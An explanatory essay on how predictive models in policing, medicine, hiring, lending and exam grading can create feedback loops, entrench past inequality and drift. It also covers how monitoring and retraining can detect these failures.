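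"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding some of the incidents that officers discover. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the system ignores 90% of the incidents found there, and in the area with 10% of the patrols it ignores 10%. The expected number of new records is then 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate in the more patrolled area and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate in the less patrolled one. These factors are equal, so the expected records match the ratio of the crime rates. However, at a 90–10 split with equal crime rates, the system keeps only 18% of the discovered incidents.

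A police force could apply this filter without access to the vendor's software. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. In simulated years of use, the unmodified system's predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct ratio. With the filter, they still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct ratio. The filter relies on officers noticing crime equally well everywhere. If they stop and search more people in one area, the filter preserves that difference as if it were a difference in crime.

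### A simulation of Oakland and a trial on real patrols

Ensign and colleagues took their data from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's 2016 simulation of Oakland using PredPol to find drug crime. Lum and Isaac trained the system on the city's police records and compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users, based on public health surveys. When they fed newly discovered incidents back into the system, its predictions moved far from the estimated distribution of drug use and repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods. These were largely minority and low-income, according to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026).

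The simulation isolates the mechanism well because the true distribution of drug use is known, so it can be used to measure how far the predictions moved from that distribution. It cannot show that any city's patrols behaved this way. Drug crime is also close to a worst case, since it rarely has a victim who calls the police. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes that arrests are only one of several sources that current systems use. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a field trial in Pittsburgh that left out arrests and drug offences and predicted from selected crime reports and emergency calls. That should weaken the feedback loop, although the Pittsburgh researchers warn that emergency calls have biases too.

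Brantingham and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test on real patrols. According to the Comparative Simulation Study, human analysts chose 20 hotspots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others, with the days assigned at random. The researchers found no significant difference in arrests by race between the two kinds of day.

The trial provides direct evidence about real officers, which no simulation does, but it only compared the algorithm with analysts. It didn't compare either with the true distribution of crime, so if both sent patrols to the same over-policed streets, it would show no difference. Algorithm days and analyst days also added to the same city's crime records, so a feedback loop that built up over months would affect the analysts' choices as well as the algorithm's, and a comparison of days could miss it. The result gives reason to doubt that switching from analysts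 to this algorithm made arrests more unequal in the short run. It doesn't contradict Lum and Isaac, who asked what happens when a system learns from its own discoveries for a long time.

### Clinical warnings that work and look wrong

In medicine, people act on a prediction of harm to try to prevent it. Suppose a model correctly gives 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients a 40% risk of a dangerous complication and the other 800 a 5% risk. Without the model, 120 patients would have the complication. Staff now treat the 200 high-risk patients early, which halves their risk to 20% and prevents 40 complications.

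As a result, the model's prediction for the high-risk group is now twice the observed rate, and its AUC drops from 0.77 to 0.66 because the patients it ranks highest have fewer complications than before. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it. Retraining the model on the new records would lower its prediction for the high-risk group to 20%. If staff treat only patients above 30%, they would stop treating this group, its risk would return to 40%, and the next retrained model would flag it again. The hospital would alternate between preventing the complications and allowing them, as the forecast alternates in the threshold example.

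The opposite case is more dangerous because the model appears to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model bases its predictions on the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours do tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

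In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. When the patients with fast-growing tumours are treated, growth rate predicts survival with an AUC of 0.60. If doctors stop treating them because of the model, 20 more patients die, and growth rate predicts survival better, with an AUC of 0.71.

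van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes. AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens, and whether that is good depends on which group moved.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
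|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row, and the early-warning model in the bottom row, where a falling AUC is a good sign. Numerical experiments also produced harmful models without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of these models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one before using a model, so the table can't be used to judge most real cases. It mainly shows that a model with a stable or rising AUC isn't necessarily safe.

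Calibration is no better as a safeguard. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where the treatment had no effect. So if using a calibrated model changes what happens to patients, at least one of its predictions must stop matching the outcomes. The stable forecast of 20 in the attendance example fits this result, because it was accurate only after people had seen it.

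To learn whether a clinical model helps, researchers therefore have to measure outcomes under the new policy rather than accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, which give a random selection of doctors or other caregivers access to the model and compare their patients with those of caregivers without access. Simply comparing patients before and after the launch is weaker, since other policies and general trends change at the same time.

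### When the untreated cannot prove the model wrong

Intensive care can combine a self-fulfilling prediction with selective labels. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that decides who may receive ECMO, a machine that takes over for failing lungs. ECMO is scarce and risky, so the hospital excludes patients with a predicted survival below 10%. These might include patients who develop severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may fall further without ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital's records will not show it.

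A prophecy can distort the evidence even if it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient would have died anyway. The death is not evidence that the prediction was right, because the patient would have died after the withdrawal even if the prediction had been wrong. A model that learns from such deaths becomes more confident without learning anything about who could have recovered.

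*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors went on treating despite a poor prognosis. Those patients are informative but probably unusual, because doctors or families must have had some reason to continue. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of prognosis after brain injury, uses the usual accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain. When treatment decisions hid whether a patient could have recovered, it asks experts to estimate what would have happened. Using their estimates is better than counting every death as a correct prediction, but the experts trained in hospitals that made the same kind of decision.

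## Does projecting the past entrench it?

In social theory, several critics argue that systems trained on records of an unequal past help preserve that inequality, much like the loop that keeps patrols on the same streets. They say this happens whether or not anyone intends it, and even if the predictions are good. Their argument covers several mechanisms, each of which needs different evidence.

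### The critics' argument

In *Discriminating Data* (2021), the media theorist Wendy Chun discusses the personality models of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that targeted voters online. Developers carefully chose the models' training data, then tested how well the models predicted that same selected past. Most machine learning relies on this kind of check. If the selected past is racist and sexist, Chun writes, the models "will only be verified as correct if they make sexist and racist predictions". Chun argues that correlation works by "making the present and future coincide with a highly curated past". Chun also points out that British eugenicists developed correlation and linear regression, hoping to control what later generations would be like, but doesn't conclude that every use of correlation leads to eugenics.

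Abeba Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2021) calls predictive models "inherently conservative" because they rely on historical data. Stable patterns in society include old prejudices, and a model learns those too. When an organisation treats these patterns as the truth and acts on them, it produces a future that resembles the past. People also lose the chance to turn out differently from others who share their recorded features.

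Birhane also argues that nobody can predict a person's behaviour exactly, even in principle, because a perfect model of a complex system would have to be as complex as the system. This argument does little to support the charge of entrenchment. If predictions about people simply failed, decisions based on them would be arbitrary and would not preserve past patterns. Birhane does not oppose all prediction, and accepts that past patterns can support statistical probabilities, which are all a lender needs.

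In *Big Bro*, a review of Chun's book, Galloway describes its view of correlation as a "structural pessimism" in which every correlation derives from past power. He also notes that Chun's alternatives take up only a few pages. Whether the pessimism is justified depends on how a particular model perpetuates the past. The table distinguishes three ways a model can do this.

| How the past persists | What a test on newer records shows | What could reveal the problem |
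|---|---|---|
| The labels record prejudice | Good scores, while the same people keep deciding | An outcome that those people did not decide |
| The correlation has gone stale | Falling accuracy, where somebody records the outcomes | New outcomes, including some for people the model would refuse |
| Decisions keep the correlation true | Good scores | Treating some similar people differently and comparing the results |

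### When the labels record prejudice

Suppose 700 men and 300 women applied for a job, and 30% of each group could have done it well. The managers hired 30% of the men and only 15% of the women. A developer trains a model to predict whom the managers hired, and it gives each man a 30% chance of being hired and each woman 15%. Its average squared error on similar held-out records is about 0.185. A model that gives everyone 30%, the true share of capable applicants, has an error of 0.192. The model that repeats the managers' prejudice scores better on the held-out test, as Chun argues. More records would not change this, and neither would newer ones if the same managers were still hiring.

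The case critics cite most often is Amazon's experimental tool for screening CVs. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned the tool because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's sports team. According to Birhane, Amazon had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men.

A shortage of women's CVs does not by itself explain the penalty. If the managers above had hired 30% of both groups, the model would have scored everyone at 30%, even though men outnumbered women by more than two to one. Either Amazon had favoured men's CVs in the past, or its developers had defined success as resembling the CVs it already held. Amazon kept the tool secret, so outsiders cannot tell which. Deleting the penalised word would not have reliably fixed the problem, because other words on a CV also correlate with gender. Birhane makes the same point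 about hiring tools that leave out race, gender and age.

The natural fix is to train the model on a label that the prejudiced managers did not produce, such as job performance. But nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, which is the problem of selective labels, and supervisors' ratings may contain the same prejudice. In the book's introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, Chun suggests another use for such a model, which is to treat its discriminatory predictions as evidence of past discrimination. The model that gives women 15% is a poor guide to hiring, but it accurately describes what the managers did, and the employer could use it to investigate them.

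### When the record has gone stale

A model can keep applying a correlation after its cause has disappeared. For example, the Chicago models overpredicted arrests for people born in the 1990s because they assigned that generation the risk of an older one. In such cases the critics' charge is a claim about concept drift, which new outcomes can confirm or refute. But the people harmed by a stale correlation are often those whose outcomes nobody records, like the temporary workers the lender keeps refusing.

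England's 2020 exam grades show how past results can limit people who had no part in producing them. The government cancelled A-levels, the exams that universities use to select students, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to estimate each pupil's grade and rank their pupils in each subject. It then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for the new pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned those grades in rank order. If one in twenty pupils at a school usually got an A in history, and a new class of twenty had no better earlier results, the top-ranked pupil could get an A, but the second-ranked pupil would get a B at best, however good that pupil was.

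Ofqual's method lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level estimates. Stinson (2022) notes in *Fuck the Algorithm* that pupils at state schools tended to get lower grades than their teachers had given, while pupils at private schools were more likely to see theirs rise. Small classes are probably part of the reason. Private schools have more of them, and Ofqual relied wholly on teachers' estimates for the smallest groups and partly for others of up to about 15 pupils. Four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades, and pupils received their teacher's estimate wherever it was higher.

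Stinson lists the episode among cases in which the algorithm was biased as well as the data. The rule would have been unfair even if every past result Ofqual used had been correct, because it capped some pupils' grades according to the results of earlier pupils and exempted others.

Ofqual had reason to distrust the teachers' estimates, which were generous. Once the estimates replaced the calculated grades, the share of entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third. The calculated grades may well have been closer to what pupils nationally would have scored. But a method can get the national totals right and still be wrong about a strong pupil at a school with weak past results. Nobody could measure how often this happened, because the pupils had not sat the exams.

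According to *Precision justice*, many analysts of the case saw structural injustice as its root cause. If a school's past results were poor because it had less money or fewer experienced teachers, a cap based on those results passes the disadvantage on, even if the forecast is accurate. If the calculated grades had stood, they would have entered the schools' records for 2020. Because Ofqual had based those grades on the old records, the new records would have closely matched them, and a later model would have shown an equally strong link between school and grade.

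### When decisions keep the correlation true

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The difference disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on these measures because they face discrimination in education, housing and work, so they are less likely to repay. Some people would say the algorithm is not biased because its estimates are accurate, while others would disagree. The bank's refusals also widen the wealth gap between the groups, and wealth helps predict repayment.

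A lender can sustain such a correlation without refusing anybody. Suppose it charges 8% interest in one district and 20% in another because 5% of past borrowers in the first and 25% in the second defaulted. Suppose also that only 10% of the second district's borrowers would default if they paid 8%. Of every 1,000 borrowers there, 250 default, 150 of them because of the higher rate. Next year's records again show default rates of 5% and 25%. The predictions are calibrated, the AUC is unchanged, and retraining gives the same model. A monitor for distribution shift will find nothing because no shift has occurred. The prediction is stable in the sense of performative prediction, and it causes some of the defaults it predicts.

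Neither the lender nor its critics can therefore tell from these records whether its pricing entrenches the difference between the districts, even if its model is accurate. If borrowers in the second district would default at 25% whatever interest rate they paid, the records would look the same, but the pricing would not be the cause of the difference. To find out, the lender would have to offer some of those borrowers the lower rate.

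Chun's introduction describes a Chicago police list of the 420 people judged most likely to kill or be killed. Officers visited people on the list to warn them. One reason for listing someone was a past arrest alongside a person who was later shot. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found in 2016 that the programme did not reduce homicides, but that people on the list became nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Those arrests would count as successes for a model that predicts arrests, but they could equally mean that officers investigating a shooting looked first at people on the list. Chun adds that the visits may have provoked violence, since one man feared that his neighbours would take him for an informer, but one man's fear is weak evidence for that.

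### An experiment with 88,666 job applications

An employer can learn whether its records underrate a group only by choosing some people the records do not favour. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) estimated what would happen if a Fortune 500 firm did this on purpose. They used 88,666 applications for the firm's jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, made between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on the application alone, and the firm hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

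Li and colleagues first had to decide what to predict. Some vendors of hiring software predict whom recruiters will interview, and others predict hiring but count everyone without an interview as a failure. Both labels treat the recruiters' choices as correct. Li and colleagues instead predicted whether the firm would hire an applicant after an interview, and trained only on people who had had one. Their model had an AUC of 0.64. A model that imitated the recruiters' choice of interviewees had an AUC of 0.77, but among people who got an interview, its scores had almost no relation to who got the job. The two AUCs are only roughly comparable, since they are for different groups of applicants. They still illustrate Chun's point about verification, because a vendor that picked the model with the higher AUC would have picked the one that imitated the recruiters.

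Firms commonly train such a model once and keep using it. Li and colleagues did not test a static model of this kind, which would have kept its 2017 predictions until the end of the study. They trained two models on applicants from 2016 and 2017, then compared them as both kept learning through 2018 and early 2019. After every 100 applicants, one of them, the updated model, added the outcomes of the applicants it had selected to its training data and refitted its predictions. It always chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired.

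The other model updated in the same way but added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of hiring + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is an applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average applicant, and V measures how much the features varied in the training data. The bonus is large for people who differ from the average in ways the firm has rarely seen. The factor of 1.96 makes the score roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the model ranks people by how good they might plausibly be.

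Suppose a firm's model uses a single feature, whether an applicant has a theatre degree. The firm has interviewed 1,000 people, 50 of them theatre graduates, and the model predicts a 10% chance of hiring for theatre graduates and 20% for everyone else. The bonus is about 27 points for a theatre graduate and 1 point for anyone else, so the scores are 37% and 21%, and the theatre graduate gets the interview. After the firm interviews 100 more theatre graduates, their bonus falls to about 15 points. If they have done badly, their predicted chance falls too, and the firm goes back to preferring the others.

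The table gives the results for 2018 and early 2019, when 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Updated model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Updated model with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose applicants the firm was far more likely to hire than those the recruiters chose. But the updated model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, even though it learned from new outcomes every 100 applicants. When Li and colleagues trained the models to predict job offers instead of hires, the updated model reduced that share to below 2%, and the model with the bonus raised it to about 15%. On the main measure, the bonus lowered the share hired by five points. That gap may have been temporary, because the updated model's choices seemed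 to get worse over time and the two models were level by the end, but the estimates were noisy.

Two common remedies did less well. Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus cut the Black and Hispanic share from 24% to 14% and raised the Asian share from 43% to 63%. A quota that required the updated model's choices to match the make-up of the applicants lowered the estimated share hired to about 10%, no better than the recruiters. The quota applied to each group of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each group, whether it contained several strong candidates or none.

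### How far one firm's records can support the result

Li and colleagues did not know how the firm would have judged applicants it never interviewed. They estimated those outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed, giving more weight to those who had been less likely to get an interview. Under this method, called importance weighting, an interviewed applicant who had a 5% chance of being picked counts as 20 people. It works only if recruiters had no useful information that the data lack. That is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little more than the data contain. The firm also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. Applicants picked by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting talent that was not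 visible in the data.

The models could also learn only from people whom both they and the recruiters had selected, so they learned more slowly than they would have in live use. In an example from the paper, if a model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it received five outcomes.

Another limit is that the label, being hired, records the approval of the firm's managers, who may have been prejudiced. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants from the training years. In the few ratings and promotions they could examine, they found no sign that the recruiters had passed over likely hires to get better workers. The study also covers only one firm over 16 months. If every employer looked for the same overlooked candidates, each would find fewer of them.

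Li and colleagues altered the data to test how the models respond when the past stops being a good guide. They made Black applicants steadily stronger through the study period, until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed, and kept everyone else at their real average. They then used each model, as it stood at successive dates in 2018, to score the same group of applicants from early 2019. The model with the bonus quickly selected more Black applicants, first because the training data contained few of them and later because those it had selected did well. By the end, almost everyone it selected was Black. The updated model caught up much more slowly because it rarely selected the people whose success would have corrected it. It caught up only because it still selected a few of them, whereas the lender accepts no temporary workers. When a group's quality fell instead, the model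 with the bonus selected far fewer minority applicants once it had enough outcomes.

A bonus for uncertainty cannot correct prejudiced labels. If the interviewing managers turn down capable women, the model will select more women for interviews, record more rejections and lower its estimate for women. The bonus may not help with correlations the system itself created either. The lender with two interest rates has enough records from the second district to be fairly sure that a quarter of borrowers there default at 20% interest, but it has no records of them at 8%. To help in this case, the bonus would have to apply to untried ways of treating people as well as to unfamiliar people.

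### Recruiters and judges also project the past

Defenders of predictive models reply that human decision-makers also learn from the past, and less carefully. The hiring data support them in part. Recruiters interviewed a smaller share of Black applicants than of White ones, and the people they preferred were no more likely to get the job. When the updated model and the model imitating the recruiters disagreed about applicants who had an interview, the firm hired 17% to 20% of the updated model's choices and 5% to 8% of the other's. Li and colleagues cite research finding that recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV.

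The best-known evidence for this reply comes from bail decisions in New York City. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past defendants. They compared strict judges with lenient ones to account for the missing outcomes of defendants who were jailed. In their simulations, following the algorithm would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any rise in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. These gains were possible while also jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

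The study is strong evidence that judges made poor use of the information in front of them, but weaker evidence about entrenchment, because it measured what defendants did after release and not how jail affected those who were detained. If detention makes people lose their jobs or pushes them to plead guilty, it adds to the records that later mark them as high-risk, whether the decision came from a judge or an algorithm. Using an algorithm to jail fewer people would do less of this damage, but using it to cut crime while jailing the same number might do as much as before.

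Comparing the average recruiter with a model also leaves out the differences between recruiters. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, a fairly lenient recruiter passed 50% more applicants than a fairly strict one, so a candidate whom one recruiter turned down might have succeeded with another. This inconsistency is unfair to individuals, but it produces some evidence that a consistent rule would never collect. Li and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues both needed it to compare strict decision-makers with lenient ones. Li and colleagues also cite a finding that 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software firm. If many employers ranked applicants with one model, it would repeat its mistakes about a person in each application.

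### Would the evidence survive in a fairer society?

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) proposes a standard other than accuracy for deciding whether an organisation may use a prediction, by comparing two policing systems. One sends patrols to places where past records show a lot of crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers when someone reports a violent crime. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, and mistakes by either fall more heavily on their residents, but the system that relies on past records seems less fair.

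Loi and colleagues argue that existing accounts cannot explain why past records seem a less fair basis for a patrol than cameras. One account focuses on error rates, but the records would still seem less fair if we demanded enough evidence before acting on them to make both systems err equally often. Another objects to adding a new injustice to an old one, but the cameras do that too, since segregation and poverty helped cause the crimes they record.

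Their own test asks whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome in a similar society without the relevant injustice. Camera footage passes because it records a crime as it happens. Past crime in a neighbourhood mostly fails, because crime would cluster less without segregation and disinvestment. Nightlife districts and busy stations are exceptions, since crowds attract theft in any society. Evidence that fails the test can still be useful and permissible, but organisations should be more cautious about using it to punish people or restrict their liberty.

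A lender's reliance on contract type would probably pass the test, at least in part, because insecure income makes repayment harder anywhere. Reliance on the borrower's district might fail if the district is poor because banks once refused to lend there. Reliance on a school's past exam results is harder to judge, because there are no records from an England without educational inequality. In such cases the answer depends on a causal theory of how the correlation arose, so people who disagree about that history will disagree about the result.

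The test also leaves out the effects of acting on a prediction. In the radiotherapy example, a tumour's growth rate predicts survival for biological reasons, so it would pass the test in any society. Doctors who used it to decide whom to treat still withdrew treatment from the patients whom the treatment helped most. The district's default rate might fail the test and yet be a good reason to offer its residents cheaper loans. Loi and colleagues likewise treat supportive uses separately, such as redesigning a place to reduce crime. An organisation therefore has to know both where a correlation came from and what effects acting on it will have.

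### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang and colleagues object to systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They apply seven objections to eight systems in areas such as criminal justice, hiring and lending. Four concern familiar problems: decisions that change outcomes, labels that are poor substitutes for what the organisation cares about, distribution shift, and social outcomes that are hard to predict at all. The other three are that technical adjustments do not remove performance gaps between groups, that giving people a real chance to appeal cancels much of the promised efficiency, and that people change their behaviour to suit the system.

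Wang and colleagues conclude that developers cannot justify such systems by appealing only to accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that those who want to use them bear the burden of proof. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author, has called the scoring of people's social outcomes "AI snake oil", a phrase Birhane also cites.

Most of these objections apply to people as well. A recruiter also predicts who will do well, relies on a limited set of past cases and rarely learns what became of the rejected applicants. Without a model, people would still have to make predictions, and in the bail study the judges' predictions were worse. But this defends a model only where someone has compared it with the people who would otherwise decide. A larger share of the interviewees chosen by the updated hiring model were hired than of those chosen by recruiters, but a smaller share were Black or Hispanic. A firm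 that measured only the share hired would not have known about the difference in race and ethnicity.

Some of the objections concern how organisations build these systems, and a different design, such as one that adds the bonus for uncertainty, can meet them. A lender could also choose at random among applicants just above and just below its threshold, and so learn whether some people it would otherwise have refused repay their loans. Neither design deals with a prejudiced label or gives applicants a way to appeal.

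Birhane wants organisations to try to understand why a pattern exists before they build a prediction on it. The lender with two interest rates, for example, would ask why borrowers in one district default more often. If the lender's own interest rate is part of the reason, predicting defaults more accurately will not fix the problem, but lowering the rate might.

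## Can monitoring and retraining keep a model valid?

Organisations that rely on a model usually monitor it and update it when something looks wrong. How well this works depends largely on how soon they learn the outcomes. An online shop knows within minutes whether a visitor clicked an advertisement, so it can correct its model the same day. A bank may wait up to three months for customers to dispute a fraudulent card payment, and a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

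### Alarms based on inputs, predictions and outcomes

A monitor can track a model's inputs, its predictions and the outcomes that follow. Inputs and predictions are available as soon as the model runs, and tracking them is a good way to catch faults in the data supply. For example, when the Boston hospital replaced its record system in 2008, a count of the old heart-rate code would have shown the problem immediately.

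The usual tool is a two-sample test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed between old and new data. Suppose the lender receives 250 applications in a quarter, and 48% come from temporary workers, compared with 40% of its 1,000 past files. If the true share had not changed, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points. The observed difference of 8 points is 2.3 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 2% of the time. For a numerical feature such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of people below each income level in the two samples and uses the largest difference.

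For many features at once, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity score k, which is high for two cases that resemble each other:

MMD² = (average k within the old sample) + (average k within the new sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. Suppose k is 1 for two applicants with the same type of contract and 0 otherwise. The lender's data then give 0.520 + 0.501 − 2 × 0.504 = 0.013. To find out whether that is large, a developer can randomly split all 1,250 applicants into two groups many times and count how often the result is at least 0.013.

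A statistically significant difference may be harmless. With 100,000 applicants in each sample, a change of less than half a percentage point in the share of temporary workers would set off an alarm at the 5% level, although it would hardly affect the lender. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A lender that tests 20 features every quarter at the 5% level should expect an average of one a quarter even if nothing has changed.

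When outcomes are available, a monitor can track the model's errors directly. Suppose the lender makes 150 loans a quarter to permanent workers, 5% of whom normally default, and raises an alarm when the number of defaults in a quarter's loans reaches a cut-off. The table shows the average number of quarters until an alarm.

| Cut-off | Default rate still 5% (false alarm) | Rate has risen to 10% | Rate has risen to 7% |
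|---|---|---|---|
| 11 defaults | 7.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 13 defaults | 26 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 16 defaults | about 280 | 2.3 | 16 |

A low cut-off gives a false alarm about every two years, while a high one almost never does but takes four years to catch a rise in the default rate to 7%. Cumulative-sum detectors improve this trade-off by adding up small excesses. Each quarter, the lender adds the default rate's excess over 5%, minus a tolerance of 1 point, to a running total that cannot fall below zero. If the alarm goes off when the total passes 5 points, the lender will catch a rise to 7% after about five quarters on average, and false alarms will probably be more than a decade apart.

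### Years without an answer

The delays in the table come on top of the wait for outcomes. If the lender's loans run for three years, it will not have a full default rate for this year's borrowers until three years from now. By then it will have used the same model to approve three more years of applicants. Crime prediction tools have the same problem. The Chicago models predicted arrests between the ages of 17 and 24, so by the time one generation's predictions could be fully checked, the next would already be old enough to be scored.

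Lenders can look at early signs of default, such as a missed first payment. This shortens the wait but adds another stationarity assumption, that the link between early missed payments and eventual default hasn't changed. A payment holiday like the American one for student loans would break that link.

Until outcomes arrive, the lender can monitor only inputs and predictions, which cannot reveal pure concept drift, as Solozobov's tests on loan data confirmed. The lender never observes outcomes for applicants it refuses.

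### A monitor on Toronto's medical wards

Input-only monitoring is more likely to work in hospitals, where many changes in the link between features and outcomes come with visible changes in patients or tests. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried it on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on admissions up to 2018, using 91 features, including laboratory tests and imaging reports.

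Their monitor applied the MMD test to the model's predictions, so it needed no outcomes. They chose this combination after comparing several detectors on artificial shifts. The monitor detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and between patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care and other patients. It also detected changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital. These blood tests help to diagnose heart failure and blood clots. It detected no shift when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks. It also found no overall shift for the COVID-19 pandemic, but a rolling 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

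Some of the shifts were harmful. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. After the BNP change, it also fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A hospital that looked only at the average over all patients could have underestimated these losses.

Subasri and colleagues then simulated use of the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating it when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best settings were an update interval of 120 days, training data from the previous 60 days, and a shift test at the 1% level on 1,000 hospital stays. They appear to have chosen these settings using the same 18 months of data on which they evaluated the method, which would make the method look better than it is.

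The updated model's reported gain in AUC over the unchanged model during the pandemic is 0.44, which is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had ranked patients perfectly, the old one would have had an AUC of at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the model's AUC for most groups of diagnoses was around 0.8. An improvement is plausible, but the 0.44 may be an error or a figure on another scale.

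The hospitals also learned outcomes faster than the lender does. Their predictions covered the next two weeks, so 60 days of recent records already contained the outcomes needed for retraining.

### Early warning in intensive care

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, examined whether shifts in the data give early warning of lost accuracy. They used 239,246 admissions to the Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. They trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, then tested them on all twelve years. Separately, they measured how much the distribution of features differed between each pair of years.

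The researchers sorted the years into two clusters by their data, and again by how the models performed. Clustering by data gave 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, while clustering by the share of deaths that the random forests caught gave 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. Both breaks fall around the switch to new diagnostic codes, and models did best on years from the same side of the switch as their training data. The researchers had already mapped old and new codes onto shared categories, but this did not remove the shift. The two sets of clusters matched more closely than chance would explain, with P-values of 0.02 to 0.03 for nearly all the performance measures.

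This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test treats the twelve years as independent. Any two series that each changed once around 2014 would match equally well, so the study has only one event, which the hospital knew about in advance. The anonymised records give dates only to within about a year. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the break look sharper, although their main conclusions held when they used three-year groups instead. They also used data from all twelve years to find the clusters. The study shows that data and performance changed together, but it doesn't show that monitoring could have given a warning before accuracy fell.

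### When accuracy falls because the cases are harder

Suppose a monitor does have outcomes, and accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%. Retraining may not help much, because the newer cases may be harder to predict for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two causes by comparing an old model with a fresh one:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. Suppose a model's accuracy has fallen 20 points to 70%. If a new model trained on current data scores 75%, the ratio of the old model's accuracy to the new one's is 70/75, or 0.93, and retraining can recover only 5 of the 20 lost points. The yearbook portraits are an example, because male and female pupils became harder to tell apart over the decades.

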